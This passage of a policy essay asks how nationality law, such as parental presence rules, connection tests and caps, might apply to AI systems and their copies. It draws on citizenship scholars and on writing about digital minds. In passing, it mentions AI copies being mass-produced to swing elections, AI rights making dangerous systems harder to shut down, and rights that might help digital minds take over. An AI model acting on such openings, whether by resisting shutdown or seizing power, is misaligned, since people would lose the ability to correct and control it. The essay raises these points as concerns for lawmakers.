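Some critics object to inherited citizenship itself. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar calls it a "birthright lottery" because the country a child happens to inherit greatly affects how safe and prosperous its life will be. *Citizenship as Inherited Property* (2007), which Shachar wrote with Ran Hirschl, compares inheriting citizenship to inheriting an estate. Shachar would tie citizenship more closely to people's actual connections to a country and make rich countries pay a levy to help those born elsewhere.

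Dimitry Kochenov, another legal scholar, calls citizenship a "blood aristocracy" in the MIT Press Reader's *Is Citizenship a ‘Blood Aristocracy’ in Disguise?* He says fewer than 2% of people ever change their citizenship after birth, so nearly everyone keeps the status they were born with. On this view, a parental presence rule only adds a second accident of birth, because a child controls neither who its mother is nor where she lived before it was born.

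Costica Dumbrava, a political scientist, wants states to stop granting citizenship by descent, partly because parentage has become hard to settle. One of Dumbrava's examples is Samuel, born to a surrogate mother in Kyiv in 2008 for a married couple, one Belgian and one French. Belgium refused him a passport, and he could not leave Ukraine until a Brussels court recognised his Belgian father more than two years later.

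The best reply is that children need their parents' citizenship. A family that moves for work might have three children in three countries, and without a shared nationality they might have nowhere to live together. Titshaw (2022), in *Inheriting Citizenship*, considers inheritance necessary even in countries with a birthplace rule. The political theorist Rainer Bauböck would also keep inheritance, but would let children inherit citizenship from whoever raises them. Bauböck adds that citizenship at birth takes a divisive question out of politics, because neither the government nor existing citizens choose the next generation.

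I find these replies convincing for children, but they do little for AI systems.

A developer can work with a system in another country every day, so the two don't need to share a citizenship. Automatic citizenship would also reopen a divisive political question, because a company could decide how many citizens to create.

Kochenov's complaint is also weaker when applied to AI systems, because an operator can copy a system to another country in minutes, whereas a bad passport can trap a person in a poor country for life.

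### What carries over to AI systems

Officials rely on a parent's past because a newborn has none of its own. An AI system has already been trained by the time it is first run, so officials could look at the system itself.

We can infer little about that training from the developer's past residence, even when the developer works alone. Ruth Keller might have chosen to train her system mostly on American sources, but another 27 days in the United States would hardly have changed that choice.

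Her residence is an even weaker indicator of how people use the system, because that depends on its customers. Loyalty is the least reliable sign, because a developer can train for it. A company whose staff had never been to Canada could build a system that praised the country and passed a citizenship exam.

The concern about self-government is stronger for AI systems than for humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that election results could depend on who can afford to create the most "voting-clones". George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida by 537 votes, so a thousand copies could have changed the result. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or give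 up one person, one vote.

A voting age of eighteen would delay the problem, since a system first run in 2027 could not vote until 2045. But a company could store its copies until then. Lawmakers might also come under pressure to lower the age for systems that were mature from their first day.

Clear records matter just as much for AI systems. A registry could identify a model's file exactly, which a birth certificate cannot do for a baby, but it would still have to decide how many persons the file represents. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists this as an open problem.

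Protecting citizens abroad would work differently for AI systems, since a state would not need to evacuate a system whose developer had a copy at home. The duty to admit citizens could be more awkward, because if Ireland expelled an American system as dangerous, the United States would have to take it back, even if that meant only storing its file.

### Comparing the options

No legislature has considered these options for AI nationality, so the arguments about them rest on analogy.

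The simplest limit is to refuse AI systems nationality by descent. Officials would not have to identify a parent or count any days. A system recognised as a legal person might also lose less than one would expect. Spiro (2025) notes in *The End of Citizenship as We Have Known It* that foreigners in the United States have almost all the constitutional protections that citizens have, with the major exception of protection from removal. But if every country refused, AI persons could all be stateless. The rule would also not affect citizenship by birthplace, which Congress could not take away by statute in the United States.

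A parental presence rule at least uses records that officials already know how to check. It would exclude a company if none of its developers had lived in the country. But if the aim is for the courts to be able to reach somebody when a system causes harm, it would make more sense to require the developer to live there now.

A one-generation limit would require even less evidence. It would break a chain in which each system builds the next, but it would not restrain a developer who builds all the systems personally. It would also revive the complaint in *Bjorkquist* that citizens born abroad have a lesser status.

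A registration deadline would produce the clearest records, because every AI citizen would have an entry giving its date, developer and file. It would be a weak limit on numbers, because a company that can build a thousand systems could also register them all, or have one of the systems do it. Strumia argues that citizenship rules should give people some control over their own status, but here the developer would have that control, and a system would go without citizenship if its developer missed the deadline.

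A test of the system's own connection comes closest to Shachar's proposal and to the "genuine link" that Bauböck and Paskalev prefer as a basis for citizenship in a democracy. A state might require three years in which more than half of the system's work was for people in the country. No system could pass in two countries over the same three years. The system that spent ten years in a Cleveland hospital would pass, and the one Ana Ortiz built for a shipping firm in Singapore would not.

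This test would be a form of naturalisation, since the developer's nationality would no longer matter. It would require logs of where users are, which could invade their privacy, and a company could cheat by sending its own system questions from American addresses. The system might be stateless for the first three years. Honohan has suggested that human children born abroad should hold citizenship provisionally and keep it only if they establish a connection by early adulthood. A state could adapt this by giving a system provisional nationality, without the right to vote, until it passed or failed the test.

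The argument for a cap starts from a thought experiment. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They expect societies would soon restrict births, perhaps by setting a quota of permits or making parents post a bond to cover the child's needs.

A cap of three AI citizens per developer would be easy to get around, because a company with 334 eligible employees could cover a thousand systems. A national quota would be harder to evade, but the government would have to decide who got the places. Auctioning them would be much like Malta's investor citizenship scheme, and a lottery would be even more arbitrary than descent. Requiring a bond to cover each system's support would avoid that choice. If a system cost $2,000 a year to run and the law required eighteen years' support, the bond would be $36,000 for one system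 and $36 million for a thousand. Rich companies could still pay that, however.

Case-by-case grants would let officials reject a dangerous system or accept an unusual one. They would also be slow, since one official deciding one application each working day would need about four years to decide a thousand. The greater risk is that a government would approve the systems most likely to support it. Bauböck and Paskalev add that a later government may see citizenship granted for political advantage as illegitimate and try to withdraw it. In 2014 Malta's opposition threatened to withdraw citizenship from people who had bought their passports.

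### A thousand copies of one system

Suppose Ortiz, who lived in California until she was thirty, first runs a system in Dublin and has a thousand copies of it working by that evening. Forty work for American hospitals and 960 for shipping firms in Singapore. If the copies have no separate claims to citizenship, every option produces at most one American. The table shows what happens if the law treats each copy as a separate person.

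| Option | New American citizens | What decides the number |
|---|---|---|
| No nationality by descent | None | The rule itself |
| Parental presence rule | 1,000 | Ortiz's years in California |
| One-generation stop | 1,000 | Ortiz's birth in the United States |
| Registration within a year | Up to 1,000 | How many forms she files |
| The system's own connection | 40, after three years | Work for American hospitals |
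| Cap of three per developer | 3 | The order in which she applies |
| Case-by-case grants | Anything from none to 1,000 | Officials' discretion |

The cap and the case-by-case grants both require officials to choose between identical copies of a system. Only the connection test gives them a reason to choose one copy over another, because the copies will have done different work by the end of three years.

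Even forty new voters from one developer might be too many. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who made duplicates might have to share one vote with them. The forty hospital systems would then share one vote. They also suggest that related copies could share rights and responsibilities, much as the law holds a person responsible for what they did years earlier. Such sharing is easier to accept when the copies are new than after they have worked apart for ten years.

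The connection test is therefore the best of these rules for a legislature that wants some AI citizens, provided that the legislature also requires registration and settles how copies vote. Counting a parent's days of residence as well would not improve the test.

### If AI systems have interests of their own

The choice between refusing nationality and using a connection test depends largely on whether AI systems have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) treats digital minds as still largely hypothetical. On its account, today's systems matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way.

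Someone who thinks AI systems have no interests would probably refuse them nationality by descent, because on this view the refusal would not wrong a system and statelessness would not hurt it. At most, such a person might accept a few individual grants that were useful to people. They would not object to a cap on citizenship, however arbitrary the result.

Some people also refuse for safety reasons. Alexander and Simon name Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark among those who fear that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon answer that people have rights, yet the law already allows governments to quarantine them and detain them before trial. That is a good answer to the worry about shutdowns, but it does not address the thousand votes.

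Someone who thinks AI systems do have interests would favour the connection test, with an exception for systems that would otherwise be stateless. They should oppose a cap on citizenship, because if Ortiz built a fourth system under a cap of three, that system would suffer for her decision. Capping how many systems she could build would be fairer, since it restricts her before there is anyone to harm.

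Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They would still allow special laws for AI systems, provided people would accept the same laws for humans who could copy themselves. A limit on copying would probably pass this test, but a permanent bar on citizenship for a system that had worked in Cleveland for ten years would be much harder to defend.

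A legislature that is unsure should start by refusing nationality by descent, because citizenship is easier to grant later than to take away. It could still protect AI systems with rights that don't require citizenship, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for giving digital people these rights, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over.

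Waiting could be harmful if developers deleted systems that turned out to have interests. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early AI systems so that people can compensate them later. If the law required Ortiz to keep her system's files, a future legislature could still make the system a citizen.
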